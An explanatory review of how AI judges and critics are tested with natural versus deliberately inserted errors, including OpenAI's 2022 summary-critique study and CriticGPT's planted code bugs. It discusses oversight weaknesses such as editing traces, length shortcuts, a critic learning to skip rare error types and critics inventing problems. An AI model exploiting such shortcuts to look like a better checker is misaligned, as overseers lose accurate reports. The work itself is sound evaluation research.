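# Natural and Inserted Errors in Tests of AI Judges and Critics

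## What a test of an AI judge contains, and where its wrong answers come from

Language models now do much of the work of checking the text, code and mathematics that other language models produce. Researchers call a model a judge when it scores, ranks or accepts other models' answers, and a critic when it writes out what is wrong with an answer. People usually hand this work to models because human checking is slow and costly, and *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) adds that judges can also explain their verdicts and give feedback. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) reports that single judges are now common in public leaderboards and internal evaluations. It studies a riskier use, in which a committee of models decides whether to accept database code and one objection is enough to reject it.

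Testing whether an AI judge notices mistakes requires answers that contain them. Some tests use natural errors, which a model or a person made while trying to do the task properly. Others use inserted errors, which a person, a model or a rule put into an answer on purpose. Results often differ between the two kinds, and which kind is easier to catch varies between studies. In OpenAI's study of CriticGPT, a critic for code, people found the inserted bugs harder to catch than the natural ones. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, report that their checker for database answers stopped inserted errors far more often than natural ones.

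### The parts of a test

A test item consists of a question, one or two answers, and a record of what is wrong. A known error is one whose location and nature are recorded. If there is one answer, the judge has to decide whether it contains a mistake, and two numbers measure its performance. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of known errors that the judge finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that it flags as wrong. Neither means much alone, since a judge that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran two critics over 484 optimisation models (mathematical descriptions of a planning problem, with the code to solve them) that experts had certified as correct. One critic reported at least one non-existent fault in 52% of them, and the other did so in 15%.

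When a test item has two answers, the judge has to pick the better one. Its score is the share of pairs it gets right, and guessing gives 50%. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 2,092 such pairs for *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. For each pair, GPT-4o expanded a correct answer into a short explanation, then wrote a flawed version with a made-up fact, reversed logic, an overstated claim or a missing qualification. They gave the judge each pair in both orders because judges tend to favour an answer for its position.

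Critics are harder to score because their written complaints have to be matched to the known errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the record of each inserted error holds its location, the original and altered text, the type, the severity, a description and the correct answer. A program gives each complaint three points for the right line number, up to four for shared keywords and one for the right type, and counts two or more points as a match. A complaint that names the right line but misdescribes the fault therefore counts as a hit, as the paper acknowledges. A similar problem appears in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), where Kamoi, Das and colleagues had models explain their verdicts, read a sample of the explanations by hand, and found that open-source models often gave wrong reasoning for a correct verdict.

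The record can also be incomplete, because it lists only the inserted errors and the same answer may contain others. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, reviewed 25 cases in which a judge had apparently raised a false alarm. None was a genuine false alarm. The judge had found another real error, the label was mistaken, or the case was unclear. A false-alarm rate based on such a record can therefore include errors that the judge correctly identified.

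### Where the wrong answers come from

Natural errors are mistakes a model makes without anyone planting them. When Venkat and Anjali had GPT-5.1 answer questions about databases, one answer included the remark that "Super Strength appears frequently in the dataset", based on a single count. The system's standing instruction to enrich every answer with comparisons and interpretation encouraged this error, so even natural errors depend on the prompt.

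Elicited errors are genuine model mistakes too, but researchers choose tasks or conditions in which mistakes are likely. Selvam and Ghosh took a passage saying that attendance in a basketball league had jumped 48%, changed the figure to 35%, and asked a model to answer from the altered passage. The model wrote 35%. The judge then saw this answer beside the original passage, which contradicted it. Elicitation gives researchers limited control over the errors. Only about half of the answers in this experiment simply repeated the false claim, and many of the others refused or avoided the point. Instead of altering the evidence, Kamoi and colleagues chose difficult tasks, such as writing a mathematics problem that meets a list of requirements.

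People, models and rules can all insert errors. For the optimisation study, specialists checked cases in which a correct optimisation model had been given exactly one deliberate fault, such as a goal to maximise where the task was to minimise. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (Jing, Billa and Godbout, 2024) used GPT-4o to insert errors into summaries of travel bookings, where a total charge of 1,078.84 Canadian dollars became 899.50. Rules require no judgement once somebody has written them. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) uses 21 of them to damage working data pipelines. One shifts the dates in a table of exchange rates, so that the pipeline applies the previous day's rates and, without any error message, a revenue dashboard shows $124 million instead of $127 million.

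### A score belongs to the judge and the test together

Belikova and Rykov (October 2026), in *Mycelium*, sort the data in tests of hallucination detectors into three groups. These detectors look for fluent statements that the evidence contradicts or fails to support. Natural data are outputs that a model produced under the intended task setting and that people labelled afterwards. Semi-natural data contain real model errors that the test builders made more likely. For example, the test set PsiloQA withholds the text a model would need to answer. Synthetic data contain errors or misleading evidence that the builders made directly. The groups correspond closely to natural, elicited and inserted errors. Belikova and Rykov warn that semi-natural data overrepresent whichever failure the conditions induce, and that synthetic data may carry artefacts of how they were made.

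They then write the score of a detector $d$ on a benchmark $B$ as

$$S(d;B) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,E,\ell)\sim D_B}\left[\mu_B(\hat{\ell},\ell)\right], \qquad \hat{\ell} = \Pi_{B\leftarrow d}\big(d(x,y,E)\big).$$

In words: draw an item from the benchmark's collection $D_B$. It has an input $x$, an answer $y$, some evidence $E$ and a recorded label $\ell$. Run the detector on the first three. The step $\Pi$ converts the output into the form that the benchmark needs, for example by turning a score from 1 to 5 into a yes or no. The scoring rule $\mu_B$ compares the result with the recorded label, and the score is the average over items. (Taken literally this covers accuracy, and the detection rate if one draws only wrong answers. Some popular measures, such as F1 over pooled counts, are not averages of this kind, but the point carries over.)

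Only $d$ is a property of the judge. Everything else, including the collection of wrong answers, comes from the test, so "this judge catches 83% of errors" leaves out half the information. The scoring rule alone can change a result substantially. Belikova and Rykov took the passages that one human annotator had marked as hallucinated and scored them against the other annotators' marks. When a match required identical boundaries, the score was 0.288 against what most of the others had marked and 0.071 against everything any of them had marked.

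### Why people insert errors, and what natural ones cost

The main advantage of an inserted error is that the researcher knows where it is. For *MedHal-Loc* (2026), a model inserted exactly one error into each of a set of correct medical statements and recorded the altered words. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) makes the same case for inserting errors into scientific papers, whose original mistakes are not labeled.

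The researcher can also set the type and severity of an inserted error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses four types of error at three levels of severity, from subtle to blatant. Each paper yields one clean copy and three altered ones, and every combination of type and level occurs exactly once across the three altered copies. Natural errors aren't balanced in this way, and they don't come in matched versions. The lack of matched versions was the difficulty in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), which compared several layouts of a model's reasoning and needed a single, known error in each.

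Another reason to insert errors is a shortage of natural ones. Jing and colleagues had only sound examples from their company's production systems, so they had to create bad ones. A model can in principle produce any number of these, but in the optimisation study, 25 of the 83 error types did not fit cleanly into any of the 484 available problems, and only 35 reached the target of 30 cases. Some insertions also turn out not to be errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* audited 40 of its insertions and judged 33 to be valid errors, 2 to be no errors at all and 5 to be ambiguous. A judge that correctly leaves the two non-errors unflagged loses marks.

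Natural errors avoid these problems, but labelling them is slow and expensive. Kamoi and colleagues needed 14 annotators and about 90 hours to label 900 answers, or about six minutes per answer. The experts in the optimisation study labelled 6,292 model outputs, but only by four broad families of error, since finer labels would have cost much more and been less reliable. A finer breakdown by type would have helped in comparing natural errors with inserted ones.

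People may still dispute the labels. Venkat and Anjali used a model to grade GPT-5.1's answers, then regraded the same answers with a rebuilt version of the grader, and measured accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.6%. Of the 410 answers first graded as wrong, 114 were regraded as correct, while 18 answers went from correct to wrong. This is a problem for a study of accuracy and a worse one for a detection rate, because more than a quarter of the errors that the judge was supposed to find were no longer counted as errors. The reference answers can also be wrong. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports that many apparent model errors in public benchmarks for structured output were mistakes in the reference answers, and that every benchmark reviewed had a substantial number of these mistakes.

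Finally, natural errors are scarce in the strongest models, where they would be most interesting. Li, Guo and colleagues left GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro out of their natural set because those models made too few mistakes on the problems to justify the labelling. The remaining thirteen models got between 15% and 87% of the problems wrong. Venkat and Anjali had set a minimum of 100 wrong answers for one of their tests but ended up with 73. As models get stronger, researchers can use harder problems to collect enough errors, but experts then take longer to label the answers.

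### Why detection rates on the two kinds can differ

If the same judge detects errors at different rates in an inserted set and a natural set, the cause may be the error mix (the proportion of each error type), the difficulty of the errors within each type, editing traces left by insertion, or selection effects in how either set was put together.

Error mix is the easiest to work through. Write $w_t$ for the share of errors of type $t$ in a test set and $r_t$ for the judge's detection rate on that type. The overall detection rate is then

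$$R = \sum_t w_t\, r_t .$$

For example, a test might contain two types of error: local slips, such as a wrong sign or a miscopied number, and wrong approaches, where the method cannot solve the problem. Judge A is very good at catching slips but poor at catching wrong approaches, while Judge B catches the two at more similar rates.

| | Local slips | Wrong approaches | Inserted set, 90% slips | Natural set, 30% slips |
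|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90% | 20% | 83% | 41% |
| Judge B | 70% | 50% | 68% | 56% |

For judge A, the sum is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 = 83 on the inserted set and 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 20 = 41 on the natural set. A leads the other judge by 15 points on the inserted set and trails by 15 on the natural set, even though the judges are the same and inserted slips are exactly as hard to find as natural ones. The two judges tie when slips make up 60% of the errors, and A leads when the share is higher. Someone who chose the judge with the higher score on the inserted set would therefore get the worse judge for natural errors.

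The numbers are invented, but real judges have similar profiles. On a set of 139 pairs that Li, Liu and colleagues deliberately made difficult, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the better answer 80.8% of the time when the flaw was a made-up fact and 36.7% of the time when it was a missing qualification. Llama-3.3-70B, a weaker model overall, scored 56.4% on made-up facts and 56.7% on missing qualifications. On a test with only these two types of flaw, Claude would score higher whenever made-up facts were more than about 45% of the test. That figure is rough, because the samples are small (39 pairs for made-up facts and 30 for missing qualifications) and the two models' uncertainty ranges for missing qualifications overlap.

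Error mixes also differ between real test sets. In the optimisation study, faults in the stated goal make up 271 of the 1,266 inserted cases (21%), but 92 of the 2,464 labels in the natural set (under 4%). The natural mix also depends on which models are included. Of the 675 natural labels for faulty code, 397 belong to one small model, Qwen3-4b. Without that model, the share of such faults falls from 27% to 14%.

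If the error mix were the whole story, there would be a simple remedy: measure the detection rate for each type on inserted errors, then average using the natural proportions. The remedy fails if the rates within types differ too. With $w$ and $r$ for the inserted set and $w'$ and $r'$ for the natural one, the gap splits into two parts:

$$R - R' = \sum_t (w_t - w'_t)\, r'_t \;+\; \sum_t w_t\,(r_t - r'_t).$$

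The first sum is the effect of the error mix. The second is the effect of everything else, and there is evidence that it can be large. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models to recognise and correct inserted mistakes in tasks such as multiplication and Sudoku. For some of the models, the inserted mistakes closely matched the frequency of natural ones, but recognition still dropped steeply when the models faced mistakes that a model had really made. These models were learning to correct themselves, not to judge other models' work, so the result transfers only loosely to judges, but it is evidence against the idea that matching the proportions is enough.

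Difficulty is one possible explanation for the remainder. *MedHal-Loc* says its inserted errors are cleaner and more isolated than many natural ones, and treats the test as a minimum, since a method that cannot locate a clean error is unlikely to locate a messy one. That is reasonable if inserted errors are easier to find, but they were not easier for the people in the CriticGPT study. Difficulty also depends heavily on who or what inserts the errors. When Li, Liu and colleagues had a Claude model write the flawed answers instead of GPT-4o, at matched subtlety, judges' scores fell by up to 40 points. The ranking of the judges stayed mostly the same, which is somewhat reassuring for comparing judges but not for estimating how many errors they will miss.

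Venkat and Anjali's results show how hard it is to tell these causes apart. They inserted eight kinds of fault into correct answers, 60 of each kind, and their checker withheld between 70% and 100% of the altered answers, depending on the kind. It withheld 43.7% of the wrong answers that GPT-5.1 had actually given, only slightly more than the 35.7% of correct answers it withheld. They conclude that tests with inserted faults overstate how well a checker detects real errors, and for this checker that seems right. But GPT-5.1 rarely makes some of the errors that the checker caught every time, such as querying a table that doesn't exist, so part of the gap comes from the difference in error types. The inserted faults were also all in answers to questions that the model could handle, while the natural errors came from questions it had got wrong.

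An editing trace is a feature of wording, style or flow that lets a judge spot an inserted error without understanding the mistake. Jing and colleagues had GPT-4o add facts as well as change them, and one booking summary then described the charge as "roughly equivalent to the cost of a new iPhone 14". A judge could flag that as out of place without looking at the booking. The change from 1,078.84 to 899.50 leaves nothing odd in the sentence, though a judge could notice it if the old total remained elsewhere in the summary. Editing traces raise the detection rate on inserted errors but don't help a judge find natural ones.

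Only some errors get into a test, and this selection can make the test too easy or too hard. Kwok and colleagues supplement their inserted faults with real incidents from public code repositories, keeping only those where the old code reproduces the symptom and the repair removes it. This is sensible quality control, but it limits the real incidents to faults that somebody noticed, understood and fixed, and unnoticed faults are presumably harder to find. Li, Liu and colleagues show the opposite effect with inserted errors. On their full set, most judges scored above 90% on most measures. They then kept the 245 pairs that at least one of the judges had got wrong, and on those GPT-4o-mini picked the better answer in only 12.5% of the cases with a made-up fact.

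## Misleading summaries written on purpose: OpenAI's 2022 critique study

In June 2022, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI published *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained a language model to criticise summaries and measured whether its criticisms helped people find flaws. They expected that models would eventually produce answers too hard for people to check without help. The experiment included both natural flaws, in summaries that were honest attempts by the model or a person, and flaws that a person had hidden on purpose.

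The study used GPT-3-style models from 2022, trained only to imitate examples written by people. Human critiques were still substantially more helpful than the best model's. The percentages below are therefore weak evidence of what a current critic could do. The design remains useful because it shows what researchers can learn from a deliberate flaw but not from a natural one.

### The experiment

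Each item started with a short story, a Wikipedia article or a web article, very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long, and a question about one aspect of it. Every question got three answers. The team's best model wrote one. A labeller (a contractor OpenAI paid by the hour) wrote the other two, one in good faith and one meant to mislead, with a flaw intended to be hard to detect.

Six other labellers then looked for flaws. Two of them reviewed each answer, one alone and one with help, which makes six conditions. They had no time limit and were told to record as many different criticisms as they could think of, rate the severity of each from minor to critical, and rate the answer from 1 to 7.

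The help consisted of eight criticisms from the same model that had written the model answers. The team sampled them at eight temperatures (settings for how randomly the model chooses words), removed duplicates and sorted the rest by the model's own score for helpfulness. Labellers could adopt a criticism with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. The model had to produce criticisms even when an answer had no flaw, so labellers with help also saw complaints about good summaries.

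| | Alone | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers: share that drew a criticism | 54% | 78% |
| Model answers: average rating out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Misleading answers: intended flaw found | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% |
| Misleading answers: share of criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Misleading answers: valid criticisms per answer | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |

### Why somebody had to write down the flaw

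The rise from 54% to 78% on model answers may overstate how much the critic helped, because people who see eight complaints may accept some that are false or trivial. OpenAI's announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), describes the result on these answers as 50% more flaws found. In an earlier trial, labellers recorded 0.74 criticisms per answer without help, 1.06 when they saw four model critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight. The number would rise if the critic revealed real flaws, but also if people tended to go along with suggestions.

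An example from the paper's appendix shows how minor an extra criticism can be. The model had summarised the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury. The labeller working alone gave the summary 7 out of 7 and made no criticisms. The labeller with help gave it 5, adopting the model's criticism that it didn't identify the Treasury as the island government's finance department. The summary therefore counts as criticised only in the assisted condition, though a reader could reasonably think nothing was wrong with it.

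Saunders and colleagues recognised that, in their data, a valid criticism of a poor answer looked the same as a persuasive false criticism of a good one, and that no objective procedure exists for telling them apart in a summary. So they asked the writers of the misleading answers to record the "intended critique", meaning what was wrong with the answer, usually a single point. The writers later judged whether each of the other labellers' criticisms was valid and, separately, whether those criticisms covered the intended critique. A labeller who accepts every suggestion gains on this second measure only if one of the suggestions names the intended flaw.

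Labellers with help found the intended flaw in 45% of cases, against 27% for those without. The paper's introduction gives this as a 50% increase, but 45 is two thirds more than 27. Each error bar is one standard error, so if we treat the two groups as independent, the gain of 18 points has a 95% range of about 4 to 32. The effect is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

The share of valid criticisms barely changed, which suggests that the help didn't make labellers much less careful. But they recorded more criticisms overall, and the figures in the table imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per answer. Every one of these answers had a real flaw, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate for sound answers.

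In the Alignment Forum post *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a former colleague of the team called the misleading summaries the cleanest evaluation in the paper. A more direct evaluation would test whether critiques make people's verdicts on ordinary answers more accurate. The team tried this with comparisons between answers, using the pooled verdicts of five unaided people as the standard. Human-written critiques improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but the improvement from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise, and the team dropped the method because it needed so much labelling. The former colleague thought that critiques would probably help with natural errors too, but that this was "much harder to measure".

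### No detection rate for natural flaws

The 27% and 45% are detection rates for the intended flaws. We can't calculate a detection rate for the model answers because nobody knows how many flaws they contain. The 54% is only the share of those answers that received a complaint.

The result with help gives a rough upper limit on the share of flawed answers that labellers criticise when working alone. If every criticism were valid, at least 78% of the model answers would contain a flaw, and labellers working alone would have criticised at most 54/78, or 69%, of the flawed answers. The limit does not hold if some criticisms were false. It also counts answers rather than flaws, so a summary with five flaws counts as caught once a labeller names one of them.

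The 54% and the 27% therefore don't show that natural flaws were easier to find, because any complaint about a model answer counted, however small, while only one particular flaw counted on a misleading answer. The number of criticisms per answer doesn't show which flaws were easier to find either. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, showed an audience a chart of these numbers, and somebody asked whether it meant that the deliberate flaws were less subtle than the model's own. Leike, who had co-written the paper, answered that the comparison was confounded, since people might introduce flaws that were not difficult to find. A misleading answer can also contain ordinary flaws besides the intended one, which gives labellers more to criticise.

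This happened in one of the published examples. A labeller's honest summary of the duties of Azerbaijan's Prosecutor's Office included "protecting ordinary citizens", which the source text does not list as a duty. The misleading version kept that mistake and changed "the police service" to "the judges" in a later sentence. The labeller who reviewed the honest summary without help caught the natural mistake. Neither of the two who reviewed the misleading summary mentioned that mistake, and only the one with help caught the change to "the judges". The intended critique covers only that change, so missing the natural mistake did not count against either of them.

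More reviewers would find more of the natural flaws. But Saunders and colleagues point out that labellers may miss flaws in systematic ways, in which case extra reviewers will tend to overlook the same ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues gave natural errors a reference description too, written by the person who first noticed them.

### How people wrote the misleading answers

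Writers were told to aim for severe flaws and to write answers that were clearly wrong but would take a reader a long time to recognise as wrong. Some answers were to contradict a part of the text that was hard to find or only implied, and others were to leave out important details that a reader could easily overlook.

The appendix prints ten sets of answers, chosen at random from cases where labellers had used at least one model critique in each assisted condition, so they are not entirely typical. The writers evidently took their instructions in different ways. Five of the misleading answers are the honest answer with one small change. In one, soldiers come to take away somebody's mother instead of her father. Another adds that the writer Andrew Birkin moved into a silver bus, and two drop a sentence. Three more replace the honest answer with a short false or inadequate one, such as "Earthquakes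 can't be predicted" in place of a paragraph about theories of prediction.

The remaining two are blank. A blank answer can mislead because the data set includes questions about topics that the passage doesn't cover, and for those a blank is correct. But a labeller needs to find only one relevant part of the passage to see that a blank is wrong, and the labellers working alone caught both. Neither labeller noticed when a writer deleted the sentence saying that the Isle of Man Treasury had almost 50 responsibilities, so the 27% is an average over flaws of very different difficulty.

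The natural errors in these sets vary just as much. Two of the model's answers are blank, although the passages covered the topics. Asked what happened when the soldiers came, the model wrote that the girl was afraid they would take her candy, but left out her father. An honest human summary gave a story's setting as a "court" when it was a golf course. The labeller working alone gave that summary full marks, but the one with help caught the mistake.

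Saunders and colleagues also paired the honest and misleading answers to test their largest model as a judge. The model had to pick the answer that the writer had identified as honest. One method used the model's direct estimate of whether an answer had a flaw. In the other, the model wrote several critiques of each answer, and the highest helpfulness score among them served as a sign of how flawed the answer was. The second method improved with more critiques but never matched the first, possibly because the helpfulness score favoured nitpicks over serious flaws.

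A judge could pick the honest answer in eight of the ten published sets without finding any flaw, just by choosing the longer answer. Ten sets are too few to establish how often honest answers were longer overall, and they don't show that the model relied on length. Because the same person wrote both answers, a model couldn't tell them apart by recognising a labeller's writing style and guessing that this person's answers tend to have flaws, a shortcut the paper mentions for ordinary summaries.

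An audience member at the 2023 talk raised the general problem of editing traces. Leike agreed that flawed answers should resemble natural ones and that removing such clues could be difficult, but said it was an open question how much this would matter in practice. The problem could be worse when an AI system inserts the flaws, since an assistant built from the same system may recognise the kind of flaw it would introduce itself. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) again warned that the distribution of deliberate flaws "matters a lot" and is difficult to make natural.

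## CriticGPT: bugs planted by contractors and bugs ChatGPT made

Two years after the summary study, McAleese and colleagues, another team at OpenAI, applied the same idea to code. They trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that reads a question and ChatGPT's answer, quotes the lines it criticizes and comments on each. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on contractors' ratings, and a critic could improve those ratings by pointing out mistakes the contractors overlook. The team used both inserted and natural bugs to compare CriticGPT, ChatGPT prompted to act as a critic, and contractors working alone.

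CriticGPT dates from June 2024 and is much weaker than current AI code reviewers, so its scores matter less here than how they differed between bugs planted by contractors and bugs ChatGPT made.

### How contractors inserted the bugs

The team called the procedure tampering. It had five steps:

1. A contractor received a programming question and ChatGPT's answer. At least half of the answer's lines had to be Python, and the team kept only the largest block of code.
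2. The contractor edited the code to introduce a subtle bug.
3. The contractor wrote an explanation of the bug, as if they had caught it while reviewing the code.
4. A critic reviewed the altered code. The contractor had to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, and otherwise had to think of a trickier bug.
5. The same contractor ranked four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth was the contractor's own explanation.

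In the paper's example, the user wants a Python function that makes a list of n lists. ChatGPT's answer used `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, which creates a new empty list n times. The contractor changed this to `[[]] * n`, which creates one empty list and refers to it n times. Both versions print the same result. The difference appears only when somebody adds an item to one inner list and it turns up in all of them. A programmer who knows about this behavior will spot the bug at once, but one who doesn't could run the function, see the expected output and move on.

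The check in step 4 was lenient. If a critic finds a bug with probability $q$ on each independent attempt, the bug passes with probability $1-q^3$. A bug that the critic finds half the time passes in 88% of cases, and one that it finds 90% of the time passes in 27%. McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce the rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for the critics and for themselves. They updated the critic twice during the work, so contractors were trying to get bugs past ChatGPT in much of the data and past an early CriticGPT in much of the rest.

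Contractors inserted bugs because many unaltered answers contain no severe bug, so a critic has little to learn from them. With unaltered answers, contractors may also be unable to verify an obscure complaint or notice an important problem that every critique missed, and they may prefer a critique for its style. Someone who has just inserted a bug can easily tell which critiques found it.

Unaltered answers made up a good part of the training data. Dividing the paper's token totals by its average tokens per answer gives about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones, although the paper calls the tampered share a "large majority".

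### Bugs that a rater had already caught

The natural test set came from ChatGPT's ordinary rating process. The team picked programming answers that a rater had scored low and in which the rater had identified a clear problem. They used the rater's description of the problem as the record of the known error.

The team compared the two sets using critiques that contractors had written without help. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. They could run the code and look things up. Their critiques were comprehensive, meaning they left out no clear and severe problem, more often for the natural bugs than for the inserted ones. The bugs they caught in tampered code were more severe on average.

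So the inserted bugs were both harder to find and more serious. Serious bugs can be hard to notice. The `[[]] * n` bug, for example, can corrupt a program's data without producing an error message. The measure of difficulty is also flawed, because tampered code still contains whatever mistakes ChatGPT made, and a contractor who found the inserted bug but missed a severe ChatGPT bug would not have written a comprehensive critique.

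A bigger problem is how bugs got into the natural set. McAleese and colleagues point out that a person had already caught every one of them. Suppose that each natural bug has its own probability $p$ of being caught by a contractor. If one contractor has already caught a bug, the chance that another will catch it is, on average,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} = \mathbb{E}[p] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathbb{E}[p]} .$$

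The second term grows as the bugs differ more in difficulty. If contractors catch half of the bugs 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, they catch 50% overall. Among bugs that somebody has already caught, they would catch 82%. The natural set contains only ChatGPT bugs that people had noticed, so it can show that those bugs were easier to find than the inserted ones, but not that ChatGPT's bugs in general were easier to find.

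A more recent test gives some idea of the size of this selection effect. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected real bugs from the history of public software projects. Human reviewers had caught 500 of the bugs before the new code was merged into the project, and people found another 500 only afterwards. AI review agents then examined the original changes without being told about the bugs. In its top five comments, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those found later.

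Some of that gap may come from how Yang and colleagues collected the later bugs. They had to trace each one back to the change that introduced it, and a wrong match would give the agent a bug it couldn't find. They checked 40 cases from both groups and judged 37 valid. In the worst case, which seems unlikely, all the invalid cases were in the later group, and correcting for them would cut the gap from 15 points to about 4. But the full effect may also be larger than the gap, because even the later bugs were ones that somebody eventually noticed.

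### What the results looked like on each set

Contractors compared critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them, but with the description of the known bug in front of them. On inserted bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The preferences on natural bugs were weaker:

| Comparison on natural bugs | Preferred | 69% range |
|---|---|---|
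| CriticGPT over a contractor | 62.8% | 60.5 to 65.1% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT over a contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0 to 62.8% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6 to 65.8% |

The ranges cover about one standard error on each side. A conventional 95% range for CriticGPT against contractors would be roughly 58% to 67%, so the preference is clear but modest. McAleese and colleagues also report the results in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a preference rate of $w$ corresponds to a lead of $400\log_{10}\frac{w}{1-w}$. CriticGPT's lead over contractors was about 90 points on natural bugs and more than 240 on inserted ones.

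The difference probably has two causes. CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs, so it had seen bugs like those in the inserted test set. The natural set favoured people because it contained only bugs that a person had spotted. Training can't be the whole explanation, since ChatGPT had not been trained as a critic and still caught far more inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to their short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs.

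These percentages are preferences, not detection rates, so a critique can win by finding the bug or by making fewer bad complaints. OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), attributes CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT on natural bugs partly to fewer nitpicks and invented problems. Both models still made many more such complaints than people did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did by itself.

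Every answer in both sets had a known bug, so the main comparisons, like the summary study, give no false-alarm rate.

### A description of the bug helps raters agree

Pairs of contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had no known bug to refer to. They agreed much more on inserted bugs, where they had a description of the bug. They also agreed more on whether a critique had found the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or made up a problem.

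This is a good argument for recording the error, but not necessarily for inserting it. Researchers can describe natural bugs too, as the team did for its own natural test set. The low agreement came from poorly rated answers that nobody had selected for a clear description, so those bugs may also have been more debatable. Describing an inserted bug takes little effort, because the person who writes the bug already knows what is wrong.

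### What a critic learns from inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues used the contractors' rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly contractors would rank a critique. They then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scores highly. Compared with ChatGPT, CriticGPT did relatively better on inserted bugs than on natural ones. The team found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

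Which critic looked better depended on whether the bugs were inserted or natural. On inserted bugs, the trained critic missed substantially fewer than ChatGPT across a range of model sizes, and the team estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much initial training to match it. On natural bugs, this kind of critic could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. The two measures differ slightly, because the first concerns a particular bug and the second concerns all severe problems. Still, testing only on inserted bugs would not have revealed this weakness.

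Besides the error mix, the result had two other causes: CriticGPT had become more cautious, so it made fewer complaints and a larger share of them were correct, and the production version of ChatGPT had received more training overall. The team therefore built a version of ChatGPT with a training budget closer to CriticGPT's. On natural bugs, CriticGPT was better than that version at finding problems and at avoiding false ones, even without any further help.

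The team recovered some of the lost coverage with a search at the time of use. The procedure makes the critic start a new quotation from the code, samples four ways of continuing, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest and repeats this for four rounds. It then chooses among 28 candidate critiques by

$$\text{score} = r + \lambda h ,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of passages quoted, and $\lambda$ sets how much a longer critique is worth. A higher $\lambda$ leads to more bugs found and more false complaints. The published results for "CriticGPT" include this search unless the paper notes otherwise, with a setting that gives four quoted passages on average. Its 62.8% on natural bugs therefore belongs to the critic and the search together.

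McAleese and colleagues also tried training critics only on natural answers, leaving out the tampered ones. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, though the evidence is weaker than for the main results because GPT-4 did the grading instead of people. The team suspects that contractors' disagreements about unaltered code produced a poor reward model.

That experiment removed two things at once: the inserted bugs and the descriptions that told raters what to look for. A fairer comparison of inserted and natural errors would train one critic on inserted bugs and another on natural bugs with equally good descriptions. In the related task of training models to fix bugs, *BugPilot* (2025) reports that training on bugs models made by accident gave 2% better results than training on deliberate ones, with half as many examples.

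The team also looked for natural errors that a person had missed. They ran CriticGPT, without the search, over a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of this data was not code. When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second contractors who had no critique gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The critic had evidently found real mistakes, though false complaints may have persuaded some contractors.

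### Could a model tell that somebody had edited the code?

A contractor's edit might leave a trace, such as a variable name that doesn't fit or a comment that no longer matches the code. To check for obvious traces, the team trained classifiers of different sizes to predict whether code had been tampered with. Guessing would be right half the time. Small classifiers did poorly, and accuracy rose steadily with size.

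The small models' failure is good evidence that there were no crude traces, because even a small language model can usually learn to recognise a telltale phrase or a consistent formatting quirk if it appears often enough.

The success of the larger models is harder to interpret. They may have understood the code well enough to find the bugs, or they may have picked up subtler traces of the editing that the small models missed. To make the classifiers more accurate, the team had also added a lot of other good and bad code to the training data, so they were partly learning what bad code looks like in general. Testing the classifiers on harmless edits by the same contractors would help separate these explanations. A classifier that flags a correct but rewritten loop is reacting to the editing, while one that flags only the broken loops has probably found the bugs.

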